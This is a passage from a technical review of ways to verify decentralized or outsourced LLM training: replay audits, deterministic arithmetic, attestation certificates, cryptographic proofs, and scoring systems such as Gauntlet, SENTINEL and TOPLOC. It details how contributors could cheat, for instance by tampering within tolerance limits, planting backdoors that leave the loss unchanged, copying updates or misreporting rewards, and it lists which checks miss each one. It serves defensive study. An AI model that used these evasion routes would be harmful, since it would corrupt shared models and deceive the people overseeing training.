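The false rejection rates of up to 0.433% mentioned earlier come from the limits before they were tripled. Su and colleagues set these limits on the first 100 steps of a run and applied them to the next 3,000. They then tested whether a client could reuse the tripled limits in other settings without recalibrating. Over 31 combinations of settings, an average of 0.055% of honest intervals failed. Changing the verifier's GPU caused no failures, and changing the input length or the choice of trained layers caused at most one in 1,000. The only large effect, the 1.1% rate mentioned earlier, came from applying limits calibrated on mathematics problems to a run on general instructions. The reverse caused no failures.

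An audit of 25 intervals has a 1.4% chance of failing an honest provider at the average rate and a 24% chance at the worst rate, so recalibrating for each new dataset is worth the effort. The reuse tests all used single-step intervals, so they don't directly establish the rate for 2,000-step intervals.

#### Dishonest work that passes

Su and colleagues tested the shortcuts described earlier, such as dropping a tenth of each batch or calculating in 16-bit precision and presenting the result as 32-bit. They also tested changes to the input, such as changing one token of a text or 10% of an image's pixels.

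For each test, they tampered with 200 of 1,000 intervals and replayed all 1,000. The check caught every tampered interval and failed no honest ones. With one-step intervals, the differences in tampered intervals were typically between about 700 and 2.4 million times the limit. Because every interval was replayed, the tests measure only whether the check catches a tampered interval once it has been selected. The chance of selecting one depends on the sample.

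The targeted attack is a harder test because the attacker deliberately stays within the limits. On Qwen3-4B, the largest tampering that passed the check changed none of the 100 predictions and raised the wrong answer's score by about 0.000003 on average, compared with 0.6 without a check.

A client can't rely on benchmark scores to detect this attack. In a run of 10,000 steps, Su and colleagues tampered with 100 steps for each of ten targets, and all ten predictions changed as intended. The image model's accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%, and the language model's accuracy rose by 0.02 percentage points.

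#### What the audit costs

The million-step run that Su and colleagues modelled fine-tunes 24.9 million parameters of Qwen3-4B. If the five-member committee replays 5% of the intervals and each interval has 2,000 steps, training and verification together cost 1.143 times as much as training alone. This ratio is 1.031 if the committee replays 1% of the intervals and 1.284 if it replays 10%. If the committee replays 5% but each interval has only one step, the ratio rises to 16.5.

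Longer intervals also save storage, since the provider keeps only the checkpoints at their ends. Going from one-step to 2,000-step intervals reduces the total about 2,000-fold, from 90.6 tebibytes to 46.5 gibibytes. These figures are for a run that trains only a small part of the model, using an optimizer that keeps no running averages. If the provider trained all 4 billion parameters in 32-bit precision with an optimizer that keeps two averages per parameter, each checkpoint would take 48 gigabytes, and the 501 checkpoints for 2,000-step intervals would take about 24 terabytes.

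The overhead figures don't include the calibration. OVIG also gives the committee access to the training data, so it can't be used with many private datasets. Su and colleagues exclude attacks on the optimizer's running averages from the attacks they promise to detect.

### Making every machine calculate the same result

If honest machines always produced identical numbers, the verifier could compare fingerprints with no tolerance for differences. Even a tiny deviation would change the fingerprint, and honest work would always pass.

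#### Recording how numbers were rounded

Srivastava and colleagues achieve this by calculating in 64-bit precision and rounding to 32 bits after each layer of the network. Results from different GPUs differ in the last few digits, so rounding normally removes the difference. It fails when two results lie on either side of a rounding boundary. For example, if the trainer and the auditor both round to whole numbers, the trainer's 2.499 becomes 2 and the auditor's 2.501 becomes 3. To prevent this, the trainer records that it rounded down, and the auditor rounds down too.

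The auditor must not copy every rounding decision, though. If the trainer gets 2.001 and the auditor gets 1.999, both should round to 2, but an auditor who copied the trainer's "down" would round to 1. The trainer therefore records a direction only for values close enough to the midpoint, and marks all others to be ignored.

With this method, all pairs of the three GPU types produced identical models, both for an image network with 23 million parameters and for GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. The trainer took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and the auditor 1.3 to 1.7 times. The larger burden is storing the record, which takes up about 18 to 20 megabytes per step for GPT-2 and over 90 for the image network. The auditor used only about 20 to 25 of the record's roughly 90 to 460 million entries per step to correct its values, but nobody knows in advance which entries will be needed.

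For the fine-tuning task described above, Su and colleagues calculate that this method would add 4.75 times as much computation as OVIG and need about 1,150 times as much storage. The record has to cover the whole model even when training changes only a small part of it.

A dishonest trainer could also falsify the record by choosing the rounding directions that produce the model it prefers. Srivastava and colleagues think this gives it little power, because it would still have to train on the right data with the right settings. The resulting models would also differ from each other less than models trained on the same data in a different order. They leave open whether a trainer could exploit the remaining freedom.

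#### Fixing the order of the sums

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) prevents differences between GPUs' results with its software library, RepOps, which makes every GPU add numbers in the same order. In a matrix multiplication, each entry of the result is a separate sum. RepOps lets the GPU calculate different entries in parallel but adds the terms within each entry in a fixed order.

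This makes the GPU less efficient, especially for small models and cheaper hardware. Training a Llama model with 1 billion parameters took 67% longer on an Nvidia A100 and 374% longer on the older T4. Fine-tuning an adapter for the 8-billion-parameter version took 126% longer on an A100 with more memory. RepOps supports only 32-bit arithmetic and one GPU per machine. Large runs use lower precision and combine results from many GPUs, where the order of the sums also depends on the network, so replaying them exactly needs further work.

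#### Finding the first difference

Identical numbers also let a referee settle a dispute without repeating the run. In Verde, the client gives the same job to two or more trainers. If they return the same fingerprint, the client accepts the result. If the fingerprints differ, the referee looks for the first point where the trainers' calculations diverged. Refereeing takes so little computing power that the client can do it itself.

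In a run of 8,000 steps, each trainer sends the referee the fingerprints of 20 checkpoints, one every 400 steps. If the first seven match and the eighth does not, the trainers diverged between steps 2,800 and 3,200. They rerun those 400 steps and send a fingerprint every 20 steps. Then they rerun the 20 steps in which the first mismatch occurred and send a fingerprint for every step. The referee then knows the exact step at which they diverged, and each trainer has repeated 420 steps, or about 5% of the run.

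The search then continues within that step. A training step consists of many operations, such as matrix multiplications, and the trainers send fingerprints of the inputs and outputs of each. The referee finds the first operation whose fingerprints differ. If the trainers agree on its inputs but report different outputs, the referee recalculates only that operation to see who is wrong. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

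If at least one trainer is honest, the client accepts that trainer's result. If all of them are dishonest and submit the same false result, there is no dispute and the client accepts it. Arun and colleagues point out that trainers who rent machines in the same data centre could also unintentionally share a fault.

### Fingerprinting every update

OVIG and Verde need someone else to repeat part or all of the training on other hardware. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) instead place an *attestation program* on the trainer's own machine. The program records every update, replays a few of them on the spot and produces a signed certificate that anyone can check later.

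For each update, the program stores fingerprints of the batch and of the parameters and optimizer's averages before and after the update. Then, with a probability of 1%, it repeats the update from the original inputs and compares the results. The random draw depends on the fingerprints just stored, so the trainer can't know in advance which updates the program will check. Each update must start from the state where the previous one ended. If the trainer aborts a run, for example after a failed check, the verifier counts the attempt as a rejection.

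Hashing billions of parameters after every step would take too long, so the program first multiplies each parameter table by a much smaller table of fixed random directions and hashes only the result. Some changes to a parameter table leave the result the same, but Liu and Sharma prove that any such change has to alter many of the table's entries at once.

For a model with 2.02 billion parameters on two GPUs, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much GPU memory. The trainer bears this overhead, and the verifier needs only an ordinary processor to read through the certificate.

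#### Asking what the model was trained on

The certificate also contains a fingerprint of every short passage in every batch. A verifier can calculate the fingerprint of a passage, such as a test question, and search for it. A match shows that the trainer trained on the passage. If there is no match and the replays confirm that the trainer declared all its data, the verifier can conclude that the passage was left out. The method is designed to expose undeclared additions even when only the finished model is public, but it covers false claims that a passage was excluded only when the training data are public. The search finds exact sequences of tokens, so it would miss a paraphrase.

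Liu and Sharma added, removed and replaced training sequences, and almost always detected the tampering at the levels that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model. But they spread the tampering evenly over the run, which makes it easy to catch. With a replay probability of 1%, the program has a 95% chance of checking at least one of 300 falsified updates, but only a 5% chance if the trainer puts all the poisoned text into five updates.

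#### What the certificate depends on

The mathematical guarantee is weak against a trainer who designs a change to leave the fingerprint the same. When the program replays an update, it compares the fingerprint of the parameters, the optimizer's averages and one randomly chosen parameter. If the trainer altered 1,000 of 2 billion parameters without changing the first two, the random comparison would catch it in about one replay in two million. Liu and Sharma therefore also rely on experiments, in which they tried to optimise a 100-million-parameter model to behave differently on chosen sequences without changing its fingerprint. The fingerprint check caught every altered model they report.

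The scheme also depends on the trainer being unable to forge, copy or modify the attestation program, even though it runs on a machine that the trainer controls. Liu and Sharma protect the program by obfuscating its code and monitoring the surrounding software for changes. They call part of this protection a best effort and have not had a full professional security audit. In a small test, they gave an AI agent the software and asked it to produce a valid certificate for a run with undeclared data. It had not succeeded after eight hours. This is limited evidence that the program is secure, because a company with a valuable model at stake could put far more effort into breaking it.

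### Which tampering each design catches

The table below compares the three designs by the resources they require and their chances of catching tampering in a single place, assuming the tampering is visible to the check.

| Design | Total cost compared with ordinary training | Chance of catching one tampered place | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| OVIG, 5% of intervals replayed | 1.14 times | 5% | Most committee members are honest |
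| Training Witnesses, 1% of updates replayed | up to 1.19 times (training time) | 1% | The trainer can't forge the attestation program |
| Verde, two trainers | about 3.3 times | almost 100% | At least one trainer is honest |

The figure for Verde assumes that both trainers work at the speed measured for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Verde requires much more computation than the other designs because the second trainer repeats the entire run, but this also lets it catch tampering anywhere in the run. The other designs suit a client mainly worried about skipped work. Paying for a second trainer may be justified if the client is worried about a backdoor that takes only a few steps to plant.

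### Cryptographic proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a contributor show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private data involved. The verifier checks a short mathematical proof without repeating the work or trusting a committee. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes such a proof for adapters. A contributor that uses data outside the permitted set, skips or reorders updates, or changes the training settings has practically no way to produce a valid proof. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that adapters are the natural place to start because most of the model stays fixed. The contributor can also combine the proofs of all the steps into a single certificate for the whole run.

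The difficulty is that producing the proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as the calculation itself, according to an early 2025 estimate by Arun and colleagues. They report that one system from 2024 takes about 15 minutes to prove a training step on a network with 10 million parameters and a batch of 16 images. Srivastava and colleagues report 22 minutes for the same work. Even at 15 minutes per step, proving a million steps one after another would take 28 years. Liu and Sharma cite a faster system that needs less than a second per update for 10 million parameters, about 1/7,000 as many as Covenant-72B has, but they still consider such methods too slow in practice.

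A contributor can reduce the computation needed for a proof by proving less. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes two systems that prove only randomly selected parts of the training, which brings back the risk of missing a single tampered step. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* mentions a proof that the finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by the auditor. The computation for this proof doesn't depend on the length of the run, but the proof gives no direct evidence about how the contributor trained the model.

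These proofs can hide the data but generally not the training procedure, because the verifier needs to know which calculation the proof is about. That is a drawback for companies that treat their training methods as trade secrets.

### Trusted hardware

Some processors, including Nvidia's H100, can run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The processor then uses a secret key stored in the chip to sign a statement about which program it ran. This takes far less computation than a cryptographic proof, though Srivastava and colleagues note it still slows training.

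The verifier has to trust the manufacturer and the physical security of the chip. An attacker who extracts the key from even one GPU can sign false statements, and Srivastava and colleagues conclude that clients would then lose all the guarantees. Su and colleagues also cite attacks from 2025 and 2026 that recover information from protected areas by observing side effects of the calculation, such as patterns in encrypted memory. These leaks mainly threaten the privacy of the data. On their own, they let a contributor falsify a training run only if they expose the signing key.

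Hardware of this kind could strengthen the other designs. For instance, it would be well suited to running an attestation program like that of Liu and Sharma, which currently relies on software alone.

### What replay cannot show

A successful replay is evidence that the contributor followed the declared procedure, which may itself be harmful. If the declared dataset contains poisoned records, the replay reproduces their effect and the interval passes. The same is true of a backdoor already in the starting checkpoint. Someone has to examine the data and the starting checkpoint separately.

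Replay also doesn't reveal what else the contributor did. A contributor that chooses its own random seed can train ten models, keep the one that suits it best and submit a flawless record of that run. OVIG prevents this by having the client fix the seeds. But replaying a declared run can't rule out that the contributor used the same data or machines for an undeclared one, which matters most to a regulator.

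Finally, replay may be too slow for a shared run. In Covenant-72B, a coordinator with one contributor's hardware would have needed a whole round to replay a single submission. It could replay a few submissions afterwards and exclude contributors that had cheated, but by then their updates would already be part of the shared model.

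## Scoring updates in a shared training run

A coordinator that has no time to replay submissions can instead test whether each update improves the model. Contributors can then calculate their updates however they like. A contributor that trains on twice the required data would fail a replay, because its result would differ from the expected one, but it should do well on this test. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, used this idea to build a scoring system called Gauntlet. It runs on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays contributors in its own digital currency. Gauntlet's scores determine which updates enter the shared model and how much each contributor earns.

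### How Gauntlet scores a round

At the end of each round, contributors have a short window to upload their updates to cloud storage. The verifier, which Bittensor calls a validator, ignores updates that arrive outside it. It then runs compute-heavy tests on a few contributors and lighter ones on many more.

#### The loss before and after an update

The main test measures how much one contributor's update lowers the loss. The verifier takes a random sample $D$ of the training text, measures the loss $L$ of the current model $\theta$, applies the update $\Delta_p$ from contributor $p$, and measures the loss again:

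$$\text{LossScore}_p = L(\theta, D) - L(\theta - \beta\Delta_p, D)$$

If the loss falls from 3.000 to 2.996, the score is 0.004. A harmful update gets a negative score. The step size $\beta$ is smaller than the one used for the combined update, because a single contributor's update is noisier than the average of many. Lidin and colleagues found that with larger steps, scores were more often negative and the ranking of contributors was less consistent.

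Even with small steps, a contributor that works the same way every round can get very different scores in neighbouring rounds. The problem is worse when gains are small. Suppose an update lowers the loss by 0.0001 on average, but the change varies between text samples with a standard deviation of 0.02. The verifier would need about 160,000 samples for the gain to be twice its standard error. An update with half the gain would require four times as many.

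Gauntlet therefore uses the scores only to rank contributors within a round, since those that processed more data did tend to rank higher. Each round, the verifier picks a few contributors at random, ranks them by loss score, and treats the ranking as the result of a match. OpenSkill, a rating system designed for multiplayer games, combines the results of many matches into a long-term rating for each contributor.

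Lidin and colleagues tested this in a simulation with three contributors: one processed the standard amount of data, one processed twice as much, and one was three rounds out of step with the shared model. The loss scores fluctuated from round to round, but the ratings soon separated the three. This shows that ratings can reveal large differences in the amount or quality of work, although none of the contributors was trying to cheat.

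#### Assigned data against random data

Contributors can read each other's uploads, so one could copy another's update and submit it as its own. A contributor could also register several times and submit the same update under each name. Either way, the update would lower the loss and score well.

To expose this, Gauntlet assigns each contributor its own text $D_p$ every round. An update should help most on the text that the contributor trained on. The verifier therefore calculates the loss score on both the assigned text and random text, and keeps a running average of which was higher:

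$$\mu_p \leftarrow \gamma\mu_p + (1-\gamma)\,\text{sign}\!\left[\text{LossScore}_p(D_p) - \text{LossScore}_p(D_{\text{rand}})\right]$$

The sign is +1 if the update helped more on the assigned text and −1 if it helped more on the random text. The constant $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the average changes. $\mu_p$ should become positive for an honest contributor. A copied update comes from training on someone else's text, so it should produce +1 and −1 about equally often, keeping $\mu_p$ near zero.

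Because each evaluation gives only a plus or a minus, it can take many evaluations to tell honest work from copying. If honest work produces a plus 70% of the time, a verifier needs about 60 evaluations of a contributor to have at most a 5% chance of mistaking either for the other. If honest work produces a plus only 55% of the time, the verifier needs about 1,100. With five evaluations per round split among 20 contributors, testing them all would take about 240 rounds in the first case and 4,400 in the second.

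The sign also doesn't show how large the difference is, so a contributor might pass by copying an update and adding a small amount of training on its assigned text.

#### Cheap checks on more contributors

Measuring the loss means running the whole model, so the verifier can do it for only a few contributors per round. For a larger group, it checks that each update arrived on time and has the right format, and that the contributor is working from the current model.

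For this last check, contributors send two parameters from each of the model's tables. The verifier compares these $N$ values with its own copy:

$$\text{SyncScore}_p = \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\theta_i^{\text{verifier}}-\theta_i^{p}\right|$$

Lidin and colleagues designed this check for runs in which every parameter of the shared model moves up or down by the same amount $\alpha$ each round. A contributor one round behind therefore scores 1. The score measures longer delays only roughly because some of the moves cancel out. Gauntlet penalises contributors that score above 3.

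Each failed check multiplies $\mu_p$ by 0.75, so ten failures in a row reduce it to about 6% of its original value.

#### From scores to payment

A contributor's overall score $s_p$ is its rating multiplied by $\mu_p$. Its share of the payment is

$$x_p = \frac{(s_p-s_{\min})^2}{\sum_k (s_k-s_{\min})^2}$$

where $s_{\min}$ is the lowest score. If three contributors are 1, 2 and 3 points above the lowest, they receive 7%, 29% and 64% of the payment. Without the squares, they would receive 17%, 33% and 50%.

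Lidin and colleagues chose this rule to encourage people to combine their processors into one strong contributor instead of registering many weak ones, but it doesn't always have this effect. Ten identical entries earn ten times the square of one entry's score, measured from the minimum. Someone with ten processors therefore gains by combining them only if this raises the score more than about 3.2-fold, and a rating based on rankings may not rise that much.

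Gauntlet averages the updates from the highest-scoring contributors, with equal weight for each, and applies the result to the shared model. Before averaging, it scales the updates to a common size so that nobody can dominate the average by sending very large numbers.

### The first live run

Lidin and colleagues used Gauntlet to train a 1.2-billion-parameter model over 20,000 rounds, with no control over who took part. The verifiers evaluated five contributors per round, and the model used the updates of the top 15. The team's training program processed about 400,000 tokens per contributor per round, but each round left enough time to process more.

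For comparison, the team trained a similar model in the ordinary way, with 15 machines that each processed exactly 400,000 tokens per step. The two models performed about equally well. Both scored 51.0% on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the open run's model scored 59.2% and the comparison model scored 58.9%.

During the first half of the run, the loss fell faster than in the ordinary run used for comparison. Lidin and colleagues take this as a sign that the payments encouraged contributors to process more data or improve their settings. They could not measure how much data each contributor processed, but estimate the total at 100 to 200 billion tokens, compared with 120 billion for the ordinary run, so the result doesn't show how efficiently the open run used its computing power. Some of the early lead could also have come from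 settings that lower the loss immediately, which Gauntlet rewards whether or not they help later in training.

In each round, the verifiers evaluated five contributors but the model used 15 updates, so at least ten updates entered the model without a loss test, on the strength of their contributors' earlier work. A contributor could build up a good rating and then submit a harmful update, which the verifiers would probably not test in that round. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that one bad update can get through before the contributor's score falls. Scaling the updates limits the damage but doesn't prevent it.

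### Gauntlet at 72 billion parameters

Covenant-72B used Gauntlet, but contributors trained for 30 steps per round instead of one, and the system scaled each update relative to the median size. Lidin and colleagues also set the rewards to keep slightly more contributors active than the model could use, so others could quickly replace anyone who left.

The table below compares the finished model with one from an earlier internet-wide run, whose organisers approved every participant, and with two trained in ordinary data centres. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

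| Test | INTELLECT-1 (10 billion) | Covenant-72B | K2 (65 billion) | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 44.8 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 71.8 | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 32.7 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 70.3 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 63.3 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

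Covenant-72B scored slightly higher than both data-centre models, K2 and LLaMA-2-70B, on MMLU and slightly lower than both on the common-sense tests. The data-centre models were trained on more tokens than Covenant-72B, 1.4 trillion for K2 and 2 trillion for LLaMA-2-70B. Lidin and colleagues caution that the models also differ in data and training methods. After further training as a chatbot, Covenant-72B correctly answered 63.9% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 79.0% for K2's chat version and 52.2% for LLaMA-2's.

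These results show that open participation didn't ruin the model, but they are weak evidence that individual contributors were honest. If two of 17 accepted updates were copies, the average would still contain 15 independent updates, and the model would improve almost as fast. Nobody trained the same model with only honest contributors for comparison, so a small loss of quality would go unnoticed. The model could also contain a backdoor that doesn't affect any of these scores.

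The participation figures also don't show whether contributors copied. In an average round, Gauntlet left out updates from seven or eight active contributors, who could have copied but could also have been late, out of sync or less useful than the others.

### When each contributor holds only some layers

Gauntlet requires every contributor to train the whole model. In a *pipeline*, like the one that trained Pluralis-8B, each contributor holds only some of the layers and passes its results, called *activations*, to the next. After the last contributor calculates the loss, gradients pass back along the chain. If the loss is high, any contributor in the chain could be responsible.

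#### Comparing paths

Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)*, propose to find the responsible contributor by sending text along random paths. IOTA is a pipeline system from Macrocosmos, the company behind Orion-100B. Its coordinator would record the path and loss of each piece of text and then calculate the average loss for each contributor $i$:

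$$\bar{\ell}_i = \frac{1}{|S_i|}\sum_{k\in S_i}\ell_k$$

Here $S_i$ is the set of text samples that passed through contributor $i$, and $\ell_k$ is the loss on sample $k$. Quinque and colleagues call the method CLASP.

A simulation with five layers and five contributors per layer illustrates the scoring. The normal loss is 4.5, and a bad contributor raises it by 10%. If there is one bad contributor, its average loss is 4.95. An honest contributor in another layer shares a path with it one time in five, so its average is 4.59. An honest contributor in the same layer never shares a path with it and averages 4.50. The bad contributor therefore stands out clearly, and honest contributors in its layer look slightly better than those in other layers.

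The simulation draws losses from a random distribution instead of training a model. Sampled losses in honest paths have a standard deviation of 0.2, so a 10% increase shows up after a few dozen samples. A 0.1% increase would take roughly 10,000 times as many, because the number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the effect size.

CLASP also relies on contributors in the last layer to report losses correctly. Quinque and colleagues suggest that these contributors could submit part of the model's output so that a verifier could recalculate the loss. The researchers also assume that contributors in different layers don't cooperate. Otherwise, several bad contributors could agree to do damage only when a particular honest contributor was in the path, making that contributor look responsible.

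Quinque and colleagues left CLASP out of IOTA's initial release, planned for June 2025. In that version, a verifier follows a randomly chosen contributor, repeats part of its work and compares the results. Contributors don't know when a verifier is following them, and their pay depends on how many gradient calculations they complete during that time. This is a form of replay, so it doesn't allow contributors to vary the method, a limitation Quinque and colleagues accept for now.

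#### Comparing signals with a running average

Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, look for bad contributors in the signals that pass between layers. They place trusted verifiers between the stages of the pipeline. Each verifier keeps a running average $m_t$ of the activations $h_{t,r}$ that it receives from the $d$ contributors at the stage before it:

$$m_t = \beta m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\frac{1}{d}\sum_{r=1}^{d} h_{t,r}$$

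Here $\beta$ sets the weight given to past values, and Dolatabadi and colleagues use 0.9 for activations. The verifier uses four measures of how far each new signal is from the running average, including the average difference and the share of values with the opposite sign. It does the same for gradients, with a separate running average.

The limits come from earlier honest signals. Suppose the middle half of their distances lies between 0.09 and 0.11, with a median of 0.10. The verifier multiplies the width of this range, 0.02, by the conventional 1.5 and flags any distance that is 0.03 or more from the median, so distances for honest signals should lie between 0.07 and 0.13. SENTINEL adjusts the multiplier during training to keep false alarms below a chosen rate, such as 1%.

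To allow for bad luck, the verifier bans a contributor only after five violations, and it removes one violation from the contributor's record after 100 clean steps in a row. It immediately bans a contributor that sends a signal more than 100 times over the limit. When the verifier flags a contributor, it also warns the verifiers further along so that they don't blame honest contributors who received the bad signal.

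Dolatabadi and colleagues tested this on a 0.6-billion-parameter model with 128 contributors. A quarter of the contributors at each attacked stage were malicious, but only a quarter of those attacked at the same time. The table below shows some of the results. Training without any attack ended with a loss of 3.82.

| Manipulation | Attackers caught | Final loss with SENTINEL | Final loss without it |
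|---|---|---|---|
| Activations replaced with zeros | 100% | 3.81 | 11.76 |
| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 3.84 | 7.68 |
| Random noise added to activations | 92% | 3.83 | 3.89 |
| Gradients replaced with random values | 100% | 3.82 | 9.60 |
| Gradients replaced with subtle noise | 75% | 3.97 | 4.22 |
| Signs of 1% of gradient values reversed | 0% | 3.99 | 3.98 |
| Signs of all gradient values reversed | 0% | 3.89 | 3.89 |

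SENTINEL caught nearly all the attacks that would have wrecked the model. It detected none of the sign reversals in the gradients, probably because honest gradients vary so much between batches that their running average barely predicts their sign.

Dolatabadi and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that attackers who stay within the limits can change the result only in proportion to those limits. The undetected reversals raised the final loss by up to 0.17, although they describe the effect of undetected attackers as negligible. By comparison, results varied by less than 0.01 across random seeds in the two attack settings that they repeated.

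#### Honest contributors banned by mistake

Detection became less reliable in harder tests. When 37.5% of contributors at each attacked stage used a mixture of attacks, SENTINEL detected 87 to 92% of them, depending on the dataset. Between 8 and 18% of the contributors it banned were honest. On a 4-billion-parameter model with 176 contributors, it detected 69% of attackers, and the final loss was 3.71 instead of 3.67.

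The worst result for honest contributors came from a test on a 1.2-billion-parameter model in which attackers sent old activations. SENTINEL caught all the attackers, but more than 60% of the contributors it banned were honest. Dolatabadi and colleagues had not tuned SENTINEL's settings for this model. A coordinator would need to test the settings on the model being trained before letting the system ban contributors or withhold payment.

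An attacker that knew SENTINEL's method kept its own running average and tried to drift slowly away from that average, and SENTINEL caught it every time. But SENTINEL banned many more honest contributors once more than about 60% of the malicious ones attacked together.

#### What SENTINEL requires

All communication must pass through verifiers that the coordinator controls. Honest participants must run the first and last layers, and more than half of the contributors at every stage must be honest. The running averages also need an initial period with only honest contributors, which lasted 1,000 of the 5,000 steps in the tests. Dolatabadi and colleagues suggest that the coordinator start with one complete pipeline of its own, then let others join. In their example, the coordinator would own 40 of 320 machines.

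The verifiers need little computing power. At the cloud prices Dolatabadi and colleagues quote, a verifier costs about $0.15 an hour, compared with $1.21 for a contributor's machine.

The alternative is duplication, which means giving every piece of work to two contributors and comparing the results. Dolatabadi and colleagues report 6,483 tokens per second for duplication and 12,966 for SENTINEL. Duplication is exactly half as fast because it uses half the machines for checking. It catches every attack in their comparison, whereas SENTINEL caught 87% of attackers, and 8% of the contributors it banned were honest. SENTINEL's extra speed seems worth these errors if the main risk is that the run breaks down. Duplication is safer if the coordinator has to catch small changes.

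### Checking generated text

In *reinforcement learning*, a model writes answers to problems, a program marks them, and training makes the successful kinds of answer more likely. Writing the answers takes most of the computing power. In *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025), outside contributors wrote the answers, while a trusted group of machines did all the training. The contributors did about 4.5 times as much computation as the trainers. Because the contributors never submitted updates, the verifier had to check only their text.

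Checking the text is much faster than writing it. A language model writes one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. A verifier already has the full text, so it can run the model over all the tokens at once. Jaghouar and colleagues say checking is up to 100 times faster than generation.

With TOPLOC, the contributor's machine records a fingerprint of the model's last internal results after every 32 tokens it generates, which slows generation by only about 1%. The verifier runs the correct model over the finished text and compares its internal results with the fingerprints. Unlike ordinary fingerprints, these allow for small rounding differences between processors. According to Jaghouar and colleagues, they still reveal whether the contributor used a different model or lower precision.

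A contributor could try to get around this by generating the text with a small, fast model and then running the correct model over it to produce valid fingerprints. The verifier therefore also checks the probability that the correct model assigns to each token. Most tokens in the correct model's own text have a high probability, whereas text from another model also contains many tokens with a probability near zero.

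Two further checks deal with simpler shortcuts. A contributor could save work by ending its answers early, so the verifier requires each answer either to reach the maximum length or to end where the model's probability of stopping was above 10%. A contributor could also choose easy problems, so a formula assigns problems based on the contributor's address, the training step and the number of earlier submissions.

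The verifier checks a random selection of the submitted batches, and contributors don't know which ones. In one of the two main experiments, verification usually took less than a minute, while the first batch of answers took about ten minutes to arrive. If a batch fails, the contributor is excluded and loses money.

The finished model had 32 billion parameters and was slightly better at mathematics and programming than QwQ-32B, the model it was trained from. Its score rose from 76.6% to 78.8% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, but fell from 83.4% to 81.5% on an instruction-following test. Jaghouar and colleagues think the gains were small because QwQ-32B had already been through extensive reinforcement learning. As with Covenant-72B, these scores are weak evidence of how many contributors cheated.

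Contributors might be able to report wrong answers as correct. For programming problems, the contributor's own machine ran the tests on its answers. The verifier checked that the reported rewards were within the permitted range, but the reward for a wrong answer reported as correct would also be within that range. The trusted machines would have to rerun some of the tests to detect this.

### Harm that does not raise the loss

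A contributor to a Gauntlet run could train honestly on its assigned text and also add a backdoor. The loss score would hardly change as long as the trigger doesn't appear in the verifier's samples, so the contributor could still rank highly and be well paid. In a run that averages 15 updates, the backdoor change would enter the model at one-fifteenth strength, but the contributor could repeat it every round.

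Gauntlet is attractive partly because it doesn't prescribe how contributors calculate their updates. That freedom also makes this attack hard to detect, because the verifier can't determine what an update should have been. A coordinator could keep some of the freedom by letting contributors choose their own settings but requiring them to commit to those settings, their data and any stored state. It could then replay a few updates after each round.

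SENTINEL does not protect against backdoors either. Dolatabadi and colleagues designed it to stop attackers from disrupting training, and they explicitly exclude backdoors. TOPLOC is less exposed because contributors never change the parameters directly and can influence the model only through the text they submit and the rewards they report.

### Power in the hands of a few verifiers

All these systems replace trust in many contributors with trust in a few verifiers. INTELLECT-2 and SENTINEL rely on machines that the coordinator controls. Gauntlet can use several verifiers, which must each hold a stake in Bittensor's currency. The network combines their scores with a stake-weighted median so that a minority can't distort the result. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, however, the verifier with the largest stake supplied the official copy of the model and the list of contributors whose updates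 it would use. A dishonest verifier in this position could favour its own contributors or let a harmful update through.

In *Bittensor Protocol*, Lui and Sun (2025) measured how concentrated stake was across the network's 64 markets, called subnets, from March 2023 to February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of accounts held about 90% of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of accounts could have formed a majority.

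These figures include ordinary contributors, who have little reason to hold a large stake. Even among verifiers alone, the richest 1% held about 66% in the median subnet. Lui and Sun also found that contributors' pay was more closely related to their stake than to the trust scores they received from verifiers. Their data end just before Bittensor changed how it values subnets, so the results don't establish how concentrated power was during the Covenant-72B run. Both researchers work at FLock.io, a company in the same field.

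Random checks could limit a verifier's power too. Gauntlet's contributors store their updates where others can read them, so a second verifier could recalculate some of the scores. For a fair test, the first verifier would have to publish the text samples and model version it used.

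## Combining updates so that bad ones count for little

A coordinator can also limit the harm from bad updates without working out who sent them. Suppose nine contributors report 1 and a tenth reports 100. The mean is 10.9, but the median is 1. If the tenth contributor reports a million instead, the mean rises to about 100,000 and the median is still 1.

*Robust aggregation* applies this idea to updates by replacing the average with a rule that a minority can't move far. The coordinator doesn't need proof of cheating because it accuses nobody, and an honest contributor whose update is ignored loses only its influence on that round. The rule also limits a bad update before it enters the shared model, whereas a replay may come too late. However, *PoCQ* (2026) points out that such rules don't exclude bad contributors, who can try again in the next round.

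Giving some contributors more weight than others doesn't help. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single bad contributor can control any weighted average. If the coordinator computes $\sum_i \lambda_i x_i$, a contributor that knows the other updates can produce any result $U$ by sending

$$x_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\left(U-\sum_{i<n}\lambda_i x_i\right)$$

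In the example, a tenth contributor that wants a mean of 5 reports 41. ("Byzantine" is the field's word for participants that may send anything at all.)

### Four robust rules

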